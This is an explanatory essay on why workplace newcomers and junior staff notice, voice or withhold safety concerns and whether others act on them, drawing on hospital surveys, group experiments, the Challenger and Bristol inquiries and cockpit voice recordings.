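Being young is different from being new, but employers often treat the two alike. *What inhibits "speaking up" for patient safety among healthcare workers?* surveyed 474 hospital staff in Malaysia. Those aged 18 to 35 had fewer safety concerns than those aged 35 to 50, with averages of 3.16 and 3.39, but withheld them about as often, so the young staff do not seem to have been especially timid. If some of them said little, it may have been because they noticed less, as research on novices and hazard recognition would suggest, or because their workplaces had fewer hazards.

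### Fear and futility

Hoffmann and colleagues gave the students six possible reasons for not speaking up. Sixty-four per cent chose fear of a negative reaction, 62 per cent said they could not predict the reaction, and 42 per cent thought speaking up would be ineffective. In *Staff Wellbeing and Engagement*, a survey of 314 physiotherapists and other allied health staff at a Singapore hospital, some respondents mentioned retaliation, blacklisting and the dismissal of concerns in written comments.

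Fear and futility are separate reasons, and a person needs only one of them to stay silent. Let p be the chance that she gives to somebody acting on her warning, b the value she puts on getting the hazard fixed, and c the personal cost she expects. She has reason to speak if

p × b > c.

Suppose that b is 10 and c is 2. A recruit who believes that p is 0.5 will speak, because pb is 5, which is more than c. After several warnings have gone nowhere, she may put p at 0.15. Then pb is only 1.5, so she stays silent, even though nobody has punished her and she is no more afraid than before. A promise that she won't get into trouble might help, but only if it brought her expected cost below 1.5. A few visible repairs could also get her to speak, by raising her estimate of p.

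A newcomer has to guess both p and c. She may start out too hopeful about p and too relaxed about c, which would explain why newcomers in the American surveys were confident early on and later lost that confidence. An unpredictable reaction is a particular problem for her because she has never seen this surgeon or foreman take bad news. People who know him may be able to choose a good moment.

The Austrian results suggest that students see speaking up as more futile as they gain experience. Students rated how much they agreed that they sometimes became discouraged because nothing changed after they expressed a concern. The average was 3.1 among the early students and 4.1 among the later ones. Confidence that they could rely on the shift supervisor was lower among the later students, at 4.6 compared with 5.8. The two groups differed by only half a point on whether the unit's culture made it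 easy to speak up, and that difference could be due to chance.

In the Swiss hospitals, nurses noticed more hazards than doctors and psychologists, and both raised and withheld more of them. Nurses were also the most discouraged by seeing nothing change, averaging 3.0 against 2.1 for doctors. People who give the most warnings have the most chances to see them ignored. Staff with a management role had concerns about as often as other staff, but they voiced more and withheld less, perhaps because they could expect somebody to act, or could act themselves.

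Some employers try to deal with both reasons by sending leaders to visit staff and ask questions. Adair and colleagues compared the quarter of work settings where staff were most likely to report such visits with the quarter where they were least likely to. When leaders asked about hazards, 62 per cent of staff in the high-exposure settings had favourable scores for psychological safety, compared with 54 per cent in the low-exposure settings. When leaders asked what was going well, the figures were 67 and 48 per cent. The larger gap for this second kind of visit is a little surprising, but the survey question about it was loosely worded, and staff who already trust their leaders may be more likely to remember a friendly visit. Leaders may also prefer to visit units that welcome them. To find out whether asking makes people speak up, researchers have to choose at random whom to ask.

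## Experiments on speaking up to superiors and on listening to newcomers

*Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014) reports a randomized trial with 55 medical students in a simulated operating theatre. The students first learned on a keyhole-surgery simulator to burn tissue before cutting it. Each then helped a senior surgeon remove a simulated fallopian tube. Following a script, the surgeon encouraged 28 randomly chosen students with lines like "Your opinion is important" and discouraged the other 27 with lines like "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." Later in the operation, he told every student to cut without burning. Students counted as speaking up only if they questioned the order and did not cut.

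Of the encouraged students, 23 (82 per cent) spoke up, compared with 8 of the discouraged ones (30 per cent). The sample was small, but even the low end of the 95 per cent confidence interval is a gap of about 30 percentage points. All the students had just practised the correct order, so few can have missed the mistake. Some of those who said nothing may not have judged the omission wrong, because they assumed that a senior surgeon had a good reason for skipping a step. With the invented figures used earlier for the other three steps, these rates would mean that about 10 in every 100 hazards get fixed under the encouraging surgeon and fewer than 4 under the discouraging one.

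The trial had no group with a neutral surgeon, so it can't show whether discouragement made trainees speak up less, as its published conclusion says, or whether encouragement accounts for the whole difference. Knowing which would help a hospital decide whether to coach all its surgeons or only deal with the few who snap at people. A single operation also can't show how long the effect of a few kind words lasts. The survey finding that newcomers spoke up more each month under supervisors who welcomed change suggests that the effect might grow if the surgeon keeps encouraging trainees.

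### Courses on speaking up

Training the junior person seems to achieve less. *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart, 2015) describes a randomized experiment at a Boston simulation centre with anaesthetists who had finished their training. The simulations included problems that came from a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist. A workshop on speaking up did not make the anaesthetists speak up more.

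At an Irish teaching hospital, 110 newly qualified doctors watched films in which senior doctors described difficult moments from their own first year and what they could have done better. The new doctors liked the training and knew more afterwards, and there was some evidence that their attitudes to challenging seniors had improved. However, their behaviour did not change, which a hospital would miss if it judged the course only by feedback forms.

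A course can teach a doctor how to phrase a challenge, but she still has to guess how a particular surgeon will take it. In the student trial, the surgeon's script changed the reaction students could expect. A student who has just heard "save questions for next time" can expect to get into trouble for asking one and to be ignored, which are the two usual reasons for staying silent. The students are only loosely comparable with the Boston anaesthetists, who were far more experienced and may have had firmer habits. A better test would train the surgeons and then count how often their juniors challenge them in ordinary operations.

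### Why criticism from a newcomer meets resistance

Even when a student questions an order, the surgeon can overrule her. In 2007 the psychologist Matthew Hornsey and colleagues tested whether people take the same criticism differently when it comes from a newcomer. According to PsyBlog's *How Newcomers Can Influence Established Groups*, they showed 187 health professionals identically worded criticisms of their hospital. Some participants believed the critic had worked there for three weeks, others for 18 years. The staff found the newcomer's criticism less constructive, agreed with it less and reacted to it more negatively.

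Part of this reaction could be sensible, although Jeremy Dean, the psychologist who writes PsyBlog, calls it "unreasoning hostility". In the earlier signal detection example, the insider's warnings were right far more often than the novice's. If people can't check a criticism and know only how long each critic has worked there, they have reason to give more weight to the one who has been there 18 years.

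A second experiment suggests that doubts about the newcomer's knowledge do not fully explain the resistance to his criticism. Hornsey and his co-authors showed 217 members of an online gaming community a criticism of their game. The critic was either a newcomer or an insider, and he either embraced another group he used to belong to or distanced himself from it. The newcomer again aroused more resistance than the insider, but both aroused less when they distanced themselves from the other group. Doing so gave readers no information about how well the critic knew the game, but it presumably made him seem more committed to their community, and people find criticism easier to accept from someone they think is committed to the group.

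This is awkward for experienced newcomers, whose main advantage is that they can compare workplaces. A nurse would naturally say that her last hospital did it better, which sounds as if she is still loyal to that hospital. Criticizing her former colleagues is also risky because, as Dean points out, it may make her look disloyal by nature.

A critic's past conformity also affects how people take the criticism. Tarrant and Campbell (2007), in *Responses to within‐group criticism*, found that people thought worse of a critic who had previously broken one of the group's norms than of a critic who had followed them. In the first of two studies, this was true only of participants who identified strongly with the group. Kane and Rink (2016), in *When and how groups utilize dissenting newcomer knowledge*, trace a similar idea to the psychologist Edwin Hollander, who argued in 1958 that a group listens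 to a dissenter in proportion to the good impression she has already made.

A newcomer who notices a dangerous shortcut may have to follow the group's norm and take it herself before her colleagues will listen to her. A nurse who silences an alarm for three months because everyone else does has shown that she belongs, but by then she may have stopped noticing the alarm.

The penalty for being new may be small, or may depend on how the newcomer raises the issue. *System-Challenging Newcomers*, a master's thesis by Dang, reports three studies with 540, 515 and 309 participants. Participants read the same proposal to change a policy, made either by a newcomer (a first-term member of Congress, a new employee or a transfer student) or by someone more established. The evidence that people thought less of the newcomers or their ideas was mixed, and strongest among people inclined to defend existing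 arrangements. Dang's newcomers recommended changes, whereas Hornsey's criticized, so the results may differ because Dang tested promotive voice and Hornsey tested prohibitive voice. If so, a newcomer would do better to propose a new way of checking the alarm than to complain that nobody answers it, provided that her colleagues still understand that there is a danger.

### When groups take up a newcomer's idea

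People's opinion of a critic only roughly predicts what they will do. Kane and Rink measured what groups did by having 183 American students fold paper sailboats in 61 groups of three. Each group worked as a production line and practised a 12-step routine. After three rounds, the experimenters replaced the person at the head of the line with a woman who supposedly came from another group but was working for them. She offered the group a better routine with fewer folds.

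The experimenters varied whether groups heard that the woman had joined them for good or that she would leave before the final round. They also varied whether she presented the new routine as something "we" or "you" should use. The table shows how many groups switched to it.

| The newcomer | Said "we" | Said "I" and "you" |
|---|---|---|
| Joined for good | 69% (11 of 16) | 31% (5 of 16) |
| Would leave early | 67% (10 of 15) | 50% (7 of 14) |

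When a group had been told that a newcomer was joining for good, changing a few pronouns more than doubled the chance that the group would adopt a better method. In fact, she worked with every group for the same two four-minute rounds.

Kane and Rink conclude that such wording matters less for temporary newcomers. These figures suggest this but can't establish it. Saying "we" raised adoption by 38 points for permanent newcomers and by 17 for temporary ones, but with so few groups the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between those effects runs from about −27 to 69 points. A companion experiment gives better support. In it, 118 students imagined a newcomer joining their project team and rated from 1 to 7 how readily they would accept that person. Permanent newcomers averaged 5.7 if they said "we" and 4.5 if they said "I". Temporary newcomers scored lower with "we", averaging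 3.1 compared with 4.0 for "I", perhaps because "we" sounds presumptuous from someone about to leave. Students who accepted a permanent newcomer more were also readier to use her idea, but acceptance made no difference for a temporary newcomer.

People who rotate through a workplace may therefore have an easier time being heard than new employees. Their hosts don't have to decide whether to accept a visitor as a colleague, and can concentrate on whether the visitor's idea works.

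Just over half of the origami groups adopted the new routine, which is a lot given that a review of 50 years of research, cited by Kane and Rink, found that groups use newcomers' knowledge relatively seldom. The routine probably did well because anyone could see that it needed fewer folds, and because nobody in the group had invented the old one. A hazard warning seldom has either advantage, since nobody sees the accident that heeding it prevents. Outside the laboratory, Zhan studied 160 teams in *Learning From the Diverse Perspectives and Voice of Newcomers* and found that newcomers' speaking up improved a team's performance only under certain conditions, which depended on the people, the team and the organization.

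In an air-surveillance simulation, newcomers had more influence when the team had failed before they joined, and when the experimenters had assigned the team's strategy instead of letting the team choose it. In each team, a commander and two subordinates tracked planes and then learned that they had either succeeded or failed. A newcomer working for the experimenters then replaced one of the subordinates and suggested a different strategy.

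The conditions that make a team receptive to newcomers are usually missing where a hazard has been normalized. The staff have worked around it for years without an accident, so they regard their record as a success, and they often devised the shortcut themselves. The teams that most need a newcomer's warning are therefore the least inclined to accept it, and they become receptive after the accident. A manager might make them somewhat more receptive before then by presenting a near miss as a failure rather than as proof that the safeguards held.

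### Newcomers who have to make their own case

In the sailboat and air-surveillance experiments, the newcomer followed instructions to speak, so the results concern only the fourth step, acting on the warning. In a study published in June 2026, real newcomers decided for themselves whether to raise what they knew. According to Silicon Canals, Phlegar and colleagues had pairs of strangers chat by text for five minutes while a third person watched a nature video. The third person then joined the pair, and the three had ten minutes to choose one of four applicants for a pilot's job.

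Everyone received notes that made one applicant look the weakest. One member of each team also received extra facts that made the same applicant clearly the best. Of the 370 teams, 28.7 per cent chose the right applicant when one of the original pair had these facts, but only 15 per cent did when the newcomer had them. Telling people that the informed member had scored highly on a test of insight did not clearly help. The researchers had not registered their predictions in advance, and a typed chat between strangers is very different from a ward meeting.

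Both groups did badly. A team that picked at random would have been right 25 per cent of the time, so the teams with an informed insider did little better than chance. In pilot testing, people who had all the information judged the right applicant to be the best 75 per cent of the time. If that held in the teams, about one in five of the newcomers who could see the right answer persuaded their team (15 ÷ 75), compared with nearly two in five of the insiders. The newcomers' rate is close to the 0.15 combined chance of speaking up and being heeded in the earlier invented figures. But we can't tell from the percentages whether newcomers kept quiet about the facts or mentioned them without changing the team's choice.

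A newcomer may have more influence when her view is certain to be expressed. Hayashi (2023), in *Newcomers and the Innovative Group Process*, used conversational computer programs to study group problem-solving among psychology students. A member who offered a new perspective changed the majority's view more if that member joined as a newcomer than if they had been there from the start. Being new might therefore draw attention to what a person says, even if it makes her less likely to say it or to persist when others ignore her. If so, a chair could help by asking the newest person for her information before the discussion begins.

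An insider sent away to gain fresh eyes may lose influence when she returns. In another experiment, some people left their group to visit one that was doing the same activity, then returned. Afterwards, everyone produced more unusual ideas than before, and the travellers produced more than those who had stayed. Yet the groups were less likely to use the travellers' ideas when they wrote an essay together. Colleagues saw the travellers as highly involved but argumentative, and thought their contributions less valuable. The travellers had less direct influence than before they left, even though their colleagues already knew them. Colleagues may not ask a nurse what she saw during a month on another ward, so the hospital that sent her should probably ask her.

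Even when everyone accepts a warning, acting on it may take several departments. The health-system survey in *Speaking Up and Taking Action* also included questions about whether staff treated problems as shared and brought in whoever could help. Psychological safety was associated with more reported safety improvement, and the association was stronger where staff solved problems jointly. This evidence is weaker than an experiment's because the survey measured improvement by what staff believed their organization was doing, and people who like their workplace may rate everything about it highly.

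### Newcomers who make the others think

A newcomer can also improve a group's decisions without offering any information. In 2009 Phillips, Liljenquist and Neale studied groups of three that were joined by a fourth person about five minutes after they began discussing a problem. According to the Kellogg School of Management (2009), groups were more likely to find the right answer if the newcomer was a social outsider than if she was one of their own. The groups joined by an outsider were also less confident in their answer and thought the discussion had gone less well. The outsider's presence apparently made the existing members uneasy enough to think harder. The improvement did not come from the newcomers' ideas.

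This benefit doesn't depend on the newcomer noticing anything herself, so the four-step arithmetic leaves it out. Similarly, audit quality rose before a change of partner, when the outgoing partner knew that someone new would read her files. The benefit is also easy to lose, because a manager who asks the team how the meeting went will hear that it was uncomfortable, and may choose someone more congenial next time.

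Every group in the 2009 experiment received a newcomer, as Silicon Canals points out, so the result shows only that outsiders were more useful than newcomers who resembled the group. Other research compares groups that had newcomers with groups that had none. Choi (2005) found that groups whose membership changed between tasks produced more ideas, of more kinds, than groups that stayed the same. When the newcomers were productive, the existing members also became more creative. In a field experiment in schools, teams that received a new colleague reflected more on their work than a control group did, whether or not the colleague shared the team's educational background. But the teams accepted colleagues with a different background less readily, and thought them less competent and less cooperative.

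### Appointed dissenters

An organization might seek the same benefit from its existing staff by appointing a *devil's advocate*, someone assigned to argue against the prevailing view. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested this by keeping the arguments the same and changing only whether the dissenter meant them. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the experiment. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and read arguments that she believed came from other participants, but that the experimenters had written. Two of the others agreed with her that the sum should be low. In some versions, another argued for a high sum, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

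The devil's advocate mostly prompted people to think of more reasons for the view they already held. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate by counting and grading the solutions people produced. Participants knew that the first devil's advocate privately agreed with the position she had to argue, knew that the second disagreed with it, and did not know what the third thought. The sincere dissenter stimulated better thinking than any of the three.

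In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says the reason is that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. That fits the second and third kinds of devil's advocate better than the first, who believed what she was saying. People seem to take dissent less seriously when they know it was assigned, even if it is sincere.

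This is a problem for any plan to make a recruit the team's official outsider. If her manager tells her to find three things wrong with the ward by Friday, colleagues can attribute whatever she finds to the assignment. It would be better to ask her to look for hazards and leave her free to report that all is well, as an inspector is. For many hazards, though, her sincerity hardly matters, because anyone who doubts a report of a blocked fire door can go and look at it. Nemeth measured how well people thought about questions without an obvious answer, so the difference between sincere and assigned dissent matters most for a hazard like the O-rings, where the dispute is about how much risk is acceptable.

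Nemeth also argues that a majority gets much of its power from being unanimous, so one real dissenter frees others to disagree, even if the dissenter is wrong. A newcomer who mistakenly reports a harmless valve as a hazard might prompt a colleague with ten years on the job to mention the alarm that has been worrying him. That would help a team like the one in Evans's story, where the experienced members already know about the problem and have stopped raising it.

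### Credibility rises as fresh eyes fade

Hornsey's results and those on past conformity suggest that colleagues are least inclined to believe a newcomer when she notices the most. By the time she has earned their trust, she may have stopped seeing what they overlook.

How bad this is depends on how quickly she stops noticing hazards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her chance of noticing a normalized hazard falls steadily from 0.6 on her first day to 0.2 after eight months, while the chance that someone acts on her warning rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.5. Leaving the other two steps aside, the chance that she notices the hazard and someone acts is 0.06 at the start, 0.12 after four months and 0.10 after eight. She is most useful around the fifth month, rather like the half-socialized recruits in March's model. But if her chance of noticing drops to 0.2 within the first month, as the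 phone experiment suggests it might for a hazard she meets every day, the combined chance falls to 0.03 by the end of that month and then climbs to 0.10. In that case, by the time people are likely to act on her warnings, she notices no more than an insider does.

The experiments in which groups listened show that tenure is not the only source of credibility. Origami groups changed their routine for a woman they had known for minutes, especially if she said "we" or was not staying. Teams that had just failed were open to a newcomer's strategy. But these groups were also new, and had little invested in how they folded paper or tracked planes. The hospital staff in Hornsey's experiment were judging criticism of their own workplace, which is closer to a newcomer's position when she reports a hazard. So the dilemma is probably real for a new employee who has to tell colleagues that something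 they do is dangerous. It is weaker for visitors and for improvements that anyone can check.

An employer could also have newcomers record problems early and leave the persuading until later, or to someone else. If a recruit writes down what looks wrong in her first week and raises it in her fifth month, the invented numbers give 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21, nearly double her best result from raising only what she still notices. But the hazard would remain for five months, which is too long for a disabled alarm. If a trusted insider raises her concern at once, the figure is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Dean's article opens with an imagined meeting in which this happens by accident, when a veteran repeats a newcomer's ignored suggestion and everyone congratulates the veteran. The insider should say whose idea it was, because a newcomer who gets no credit may stop recording problems.

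## Accident inquiries and cockpit recordings: warnings that were given and not acted on

Experiments on speaking up last minutes or hours, but a public inquiry can trace what happened to a real warning over several years and question both the person who gave it and the people who received it. The inquiries into the Challenger space shuttle disaster and children's heart surgery at Bristol each heard from someone who had become worried soon after starting the job.

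### Richard Cook and the shuttle's seals

On 23 July 1985, six months before the Challenger accident, NASA budget analyst Richard Cook sent his superior, Michael Mann, a memo about the O-rings in the shuttle's boosters. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), Cook called the charring of the seals "a potentially major problem affecting both flight safety and program costs" and wrote that a failure would "certainly be catastrophic". Mann told the newspaper that Cook had joined NASA as a speech writer less than three weeks earlier and had no technical training. But Cook told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) that NASA had hired him as a resource analyst after years in other government agencies and some work on defence hardware. By both accounts, he was new to the shuttle and not an engineer.

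Each joint in a booster had two O-rings, so that the second could hold if the first failed. Cook testified that engineers at NASA headquarters had told him that movement in the joint could lift the second ring off its seat, leaving no spare, and that NASA had known this for two or three years. Hot gas had also eaten into some of the rings, and the engineers weren't sure why. Cook said he wrote this up as he heard it, without adding his own judgement. He noted in the memo that the managers responsible were treating the problem "with the utmost seriousness".

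Insiders had noticed the hazard long before Cook arrived, and some had formally accepted it. NASA had put the main O-ring in Category 1 of its list of critical items, and less than a month later, the Los Angeles Times reported, a senior official signed a waiver that let the boosters fly anyway. Eight days after Cook's memo, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, gave much the same warning. In *Memo from R. M. Boisjoly to R. K. Lund* (1985), he told his vice-president of engineering that the O-rings could fail disastrously. He wrote in the Online Ethics Center's *Pre-Disaster Background* that an attempt to set up a team on the seals had "virtually failed" on 19 July. His memo led the company to form one, which first met on 15 August, but the flights continued.

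Mann followed up on Cook's memo. He testified that he had assigned it as a training exercise, to find out what the charring involved and what it might cost. He showed the memo to the Comptroller and the deputy, told Cook to take it back to the engineers, and asked them himself whether it was accurate. He came away feeling that it might have overstated their concerns, and was satisfied that they were dealing with the problem. His office did not evaluate safety, so it largely stopped working on the issue. Jesse Moore, who ran the shuttle programme, and Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters, said they had not seen the memo before the accident.

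The budget office sensibly checked Cook's warning with the experts, but they were the same engineers who had raised the concern with him. It is unclear why they sounded calmer to Mann. Cook may have misunderstood them, or they may have been franker with a newcomer who had no authority than with the head of his branch. David Winterhalter, who led the headquarters propulsion group, testified that none of his people had told him of a flight safety problem. Yet six days after the accident, Cook wrote in a second memo that senior engineers in that group had raised problems with booster safety and that managers had given them too little attention.

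Cook had no engineering training, no data of his own, and no cost estimate, which his office had asked for and could have used. He testified that NASA's Administrator did hear about the seals that August, but as a budget threat. At the hearing, the commission's chairman, William Rogers, asked whether Cook's short time at NASA had improved his ability to judge what others had decided, then did not pursue the question.

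Cook was right about one technical fact. Mulloy had told the commission that morning that the rings had shown no significant erosion in the year before the accident, and Cook replied that he understood there had been some in 1985. In the afternoon, Mulloy explained that he had meant only the joints between booster segments. Rings in the nozzle joints had eroded in 1985, including a secondary ring in April.

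The last of the four steps failed. The engineers had noticed the hazard, and Cook reported it within weeks, though he left others to judge it. His own alarm also faded quickly. By the autumn of 1985, after a flight with no erosion, he was telling his managers that the repair might be less serious than it had looked.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, was also an outsider. At the same hearing, he reported putting a piece of seal material in ice water and finding that it did not spring back when he released it. Mulloy agreed that NASA's data showed the same tendency, and said Thiokol had presented test results on it the day before the launch. Like Cook, Feynman was repeating something insiders knew, but he had a famous name, a seat on the commission and a demonstration anyone could follow.

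### Stephen Bolsin and the heart unit at Bristol

Stephen Bolsin was an experienced newcomer when he joined the Bristol Royal Infirmary as a consultant anaesthetist in September 1988, having seen heart surgery at the Brompton Hospital. Operations on children took longer at Bristol, and the children spent longer on the heart-lung machine. He worried that more of them were dying as a result. The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry's *The Expression of Concerns by Individuals and Reaction to Those Concerns* traces what he did about it over more than six years. The table lists some of the people he told.

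| When | Whom Bolsin told | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1989 | Cedric Prys-Roberts, professor of anaesthesia | Advised him to keep a record |
| August 1990 | John Roylance, general manager and later chief executive | Replied only about the hospital's application for trust status |
| 1991 | Peter Baskett, a senior anaesthetist, at a meeting | Told him to "keep his head down", by Bolsin's account |
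| Early 1993 | John Farndon, head of surgery at the university | Advised him to check the data and share them with the unit |
| November 1993 | John Vann Jones, head of cardiac services | Questioned some figures and expected him to come back |
| December 1993 | Jane Ashwell, Department of Health | Wrote to Farndon |
| July 1994 | Peter Doyle, Department of Health | Filed the data unread and wrote to the hospital for reassurance |

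Few of these people dismissed him outright. Most gave reasonable advice or passed the matter on, and each could believe that someone else was dealing with it.

Others had seen the problem before Bolsin did. In 1986 a Welsh professor, Andrew Henderson, wrote that it was "no secret" that people ranked Bristol's children's heart surgery at the bottom of the UK league for quality. The unit's annual reports gave its death rate for babies under one beside a national figure, and in 1989/90 it was 37.5 per cent, against 18.8 per cent nationally. The reports circulated in the hospital, but nobody had a duty to act on them. Prys-Roberts said in evidence that all the cardiac anaesthetists had expressed concern at some stage. Bolsin differed from most of his colleagues mainly by persisting longer.

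The figures were harder to judge at the time than they seem now. The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry records that the unit did 39 open-heart operations on babies under one in 1990 and that five of the babies died. That death rate of 12.8 per cent was well below the unit's 32.2 per cent for 1984 to 1989, when the national rate was 21.2 per cent. A unit performing exactly at the national rate would have a year that good about one time in seven by chance, but a surgeon could have cited 1990 as proof that the trouble was over.

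One bad year is also weak evidence. At Bristol's earlier rate, 39 operations would lead to 12 or 13 deaths, compared with about 8 at the national rate, but an average unit would still have 13 or more deaths in about one year in 19. Several years together are much stronger evidence. If the unit did 39 such operations in each of the six years, it had about 75 deaths where an average unit would expect 50, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The Bristol doctors pooled their figures in this way and, by 1989, had a consistent pattern of poor results. More difficult cases could still have explained the pattern, and one of the two surgeons, Wisheart, blamed a small number of complex procedures for the 1989/90 figure.

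Bolsin's warnings also had weaknesses. His 1990 letter to Roylance said that Bristol's death rate for babies was among the highest in the country and that "the problem should be addressed". But the letter was mainly about the hospital's application to become a self-governing trust. The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry's *Final Report* quotes its ending, in which Bolsin hoped that Roylance's reply would persuade him of the benefits of trust status. Bolsin and a colleague, Andrew Black, then collected data on 233 children without telling the surgeons, because Bolsin feared that telling them would hinder the work. The figures he showed Vann Jones contained an error, for which he eventually apologized to Roylance.

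Bolsin's secrecy is understandable. He said Wisheart had rebuked him at a meeting for taking information to "outsiders", though Wisheart denied that the meeting took place. After Bolsin wrote in the minutes of a 1991 meeting that colleagues had thought mortality was "reaching crisis proportions", another anaesthetist told him not to produce minutes again. But because Bolsin kept the data from the surgeons, they never had to respond to it. Wisheart testified that he first heard of the data in February 1995.

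Even Bolsin sometimes kept quiet. In April 1994 a colleague arranged a private dinner so that Bolsin and Gianni Angelini, the professor of cardiac surgery, could raise their concerns with Wisheart. The colleague asked whether they had any concerns, and neither of them replied. Three days later Wisheart told the hospital's board that the unit was getting excellent results with children. Bolsin was no longer a shy newcomer, having been at Bristol for more than five years, so his silence shows that the third step can fail years after a person has first spoken up.

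A warning could also change as it passed from one person to the next. Bolsin warned John Zorab, an anaesthetist at another Bristol hospital, who wrote to Terence English, a leading surgeon, in July 1992. English looked again at a table of death rates in which Bristol's were the worst of any centre. He said he raised the death rates with Norman Halliday, the official who served the national group overseeing such centres, and asked Halliday to pass on his reservations. Halliday remembered the reservations as being about how few operations Bristol did. The group's members did not hear what the reservations were.

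Halliday had earlier said he could not take Henderson's complaint further because it came without evidence. In 1992, after a colleague had given him Bristol's death rates, he took no action because nobody had told him they showed a problem. He wanted a concern and its evidence together, which is a lot to expect of a newcomer who may have only one of them.

At Bristol, as at NASA, complaints tended to go back to the people they were about. Wisheart was also the hospital's medical director. When a regional manager complained to Roylance in 1991 about the cardiac service, Wisheart drafted the reply. In 1992, a parent who had read critical articles in the magazine *Private Eye* asked about the unit, and Wisheart again drafted the reply, writing that the unit's results were good. More credibility could not have helped Bolsin much while his complaints took that route, and Angelini and Farndon,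 who were professors, got little further.

In January 1995 the unit planned to operate on Joshua Loveday, aged 18 months, to correct the main arteries of his heart. Angelini urged Wisheart not to go ahead. Nine doctors met the evening before and all agreed there was no clinical reason to stop, though Bolsin objected on other grounds. Joshua died after the operation. Roylance then had two outside specialists review the service. They found a problem with its results, but their first draft classed only Wisheart as a higher-risk surgeon and said that the unit's other surgeon, Dhasmana, who had operated on Joshua, compared well with the best in the country. The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry quotes their view that nobody could determine why a related operation on newborns had gone so badly, and that blaming surgical skill alone would be shortsighted. Bolsin had been right that too many children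 were dying, but the reasons remained uncertain.

The public inquiry's report, *Learning from Bristol* (July 2001), concluded that Bolsin had been right to persist. According to BBC News, it criticized Roylance for relying too heavily on Wisheart and for inaction, including on the 1990 letter, though it acknowledged that Bolsin might not have put his concerns "sufficiently clearly or strongly". Bolsin said his part in the affair had kept him from finding another job in Britain, and he moved to Australia.

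### What pilots said before they crashed

An inquiry depends on what witnesses remember, and at Bristol they contradicted one another about whether whole conversations had taken place. A cockpit voice recorder avoids this problem by preserving the warning and the reply. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, collected transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018 that killed 11,001 people. Research assistants read 14,128 remarks by captains, first officers and flight engineers, marked each one that raised a hazard, and recorded how others responded within the next three remarks.

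Somebody raised a hazard in all but two of the accidents, one of which was the bombing of Air India 182. On average, 14 per cent of the crew's remarks raised a hazard. Earlier research, mostly with imagined or simulated dangers, suggested that people voice only about 44 per cent of their concerns, and Noort and colleagues argue that real danger makes people speak up.

But the two figures measure different things. The recordings show whether anyone mentioned any hazard, while the 44 per cent is a share of all the concerns people had. The transcripts average about 82 remarks by these crew members. Even if each remark had only a 5 per cent chance of mentioning a hazard, more than 98 per cent of transcripts that long would contain at least one mention. The recordings also can't show whether a pilot who named one danger kept quiet about a more important one.

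The assistants scored responses as −1 for disagreement, 0 for no response, 1 for agreement and 2 for immediate action. The average was 0.89, so crews mostly listened. In 82 accidents they responded well every time, and in 33 they responded poorly at least twice. Noort and colleagues write in their discussion that crews "often ignored or rejected" concerns, which is true of a substantial minority of accidents but sounds bleaker than the average score.

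The conclusion that speaking up is not enough rests on accidents in which a warning went unheeded and others in which the crew recognized the danger but could not avert it. On Kalitta 808, the flight engineer warned twice that the aircraft was flying too slowly while the others were busy looking for a light to guide the landing. The aircraft stalled and crashed. The crew of SAS 751 recognized that their engines were failing after taking in ice, but could do nothing about it. On a US Air Force flight, the co-pilot remarked on "a lot of birds" and the captain agreed, but they had no time to respond before the crash, which killed 24 people. Better listening might have helped the first crew, but the other two needed an earlier warning or a different aircraft.

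Crews raised fewer hazards in accidents where the responses were poorer. Poor listening may have discouraged them, as a supervisor's reaction can discourage a new employee. The link is weak, though, accounting for about 4 per cent of the differences between accidents. It could also arise because an obvious emergency, such as smoke in the cabin, gives everyone more to mention and makes each remark harder to ignore.

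Two other results in the paper are not safe to rely on until someone reruns the analysis. One is that crews listened less well to junior members than to captains, and the other is that listening improved after airlines began training crews in teamwork around 1981. The first is printed with an F value of 1.345 and a p-value of 0.002, but with the stated degrees of freedom that F value would give a p-value of about 0.25, which could easily be chance. The second has the same problem. The mismatches may be printing errors. The coding is also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers tested agreement between coders on only two transcripts.

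Junior crew members are not necessarily new. A first officer with ten years at the airline counted as junior to a captain in his first week. The recordings are therefore evidence about rank and about listening in general, but they can't show whether crews took newcomers less seriously.

### Near misses and later research on listening

In *Safety listening in high-risk situations*, Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) examined 45 cockpit transcripts from crashes and near misses. They concluded that when crew members engaged with a concern, the team could build a shared and accurate picture of the danger, which might avert an accident. The study was a close reading of a small number of cases, so it is better evidence of how listening could help than of how often it does.

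*Safety listening*, a thesis, includes a larger analysis of 412 incidents. When a team had lost track of what was happening, listening to a concern helped it recover, and incidents in which teams recovered were less severe. This fits Kalitta 808, where the flight engineer knew about the airspeed while the others were focused on something else. It fits Bristol less well, because the doctors there had the figures for years and disagreed about what they meant, so hearing the concern again would not have been enough.

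Pandolfo and colleagues built their six behaviours into EARS, a coding tool for measuring listening. Coders using it agreed well with each other, scoring 0.80 to 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In the accident study, agreement on spotting hazard remarks was 0.62. LSE, the university where they developed EARS, suggests using it to compare how people respond before and after training.

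The categories also clarify what went wrong in the cases the two inquiries examined. Mann questioned the concern, which counts as sensemaking, and then declined to take it further. Doyle's response to Bolsin's envelope looks more like token listening. He wrote to the hospital, and Roylance assured him that the board was aware of the problem, although the board had never heard of it. A study that measured only whether Doyle responded would have counted this as a success.

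### Hindsight and missing cases

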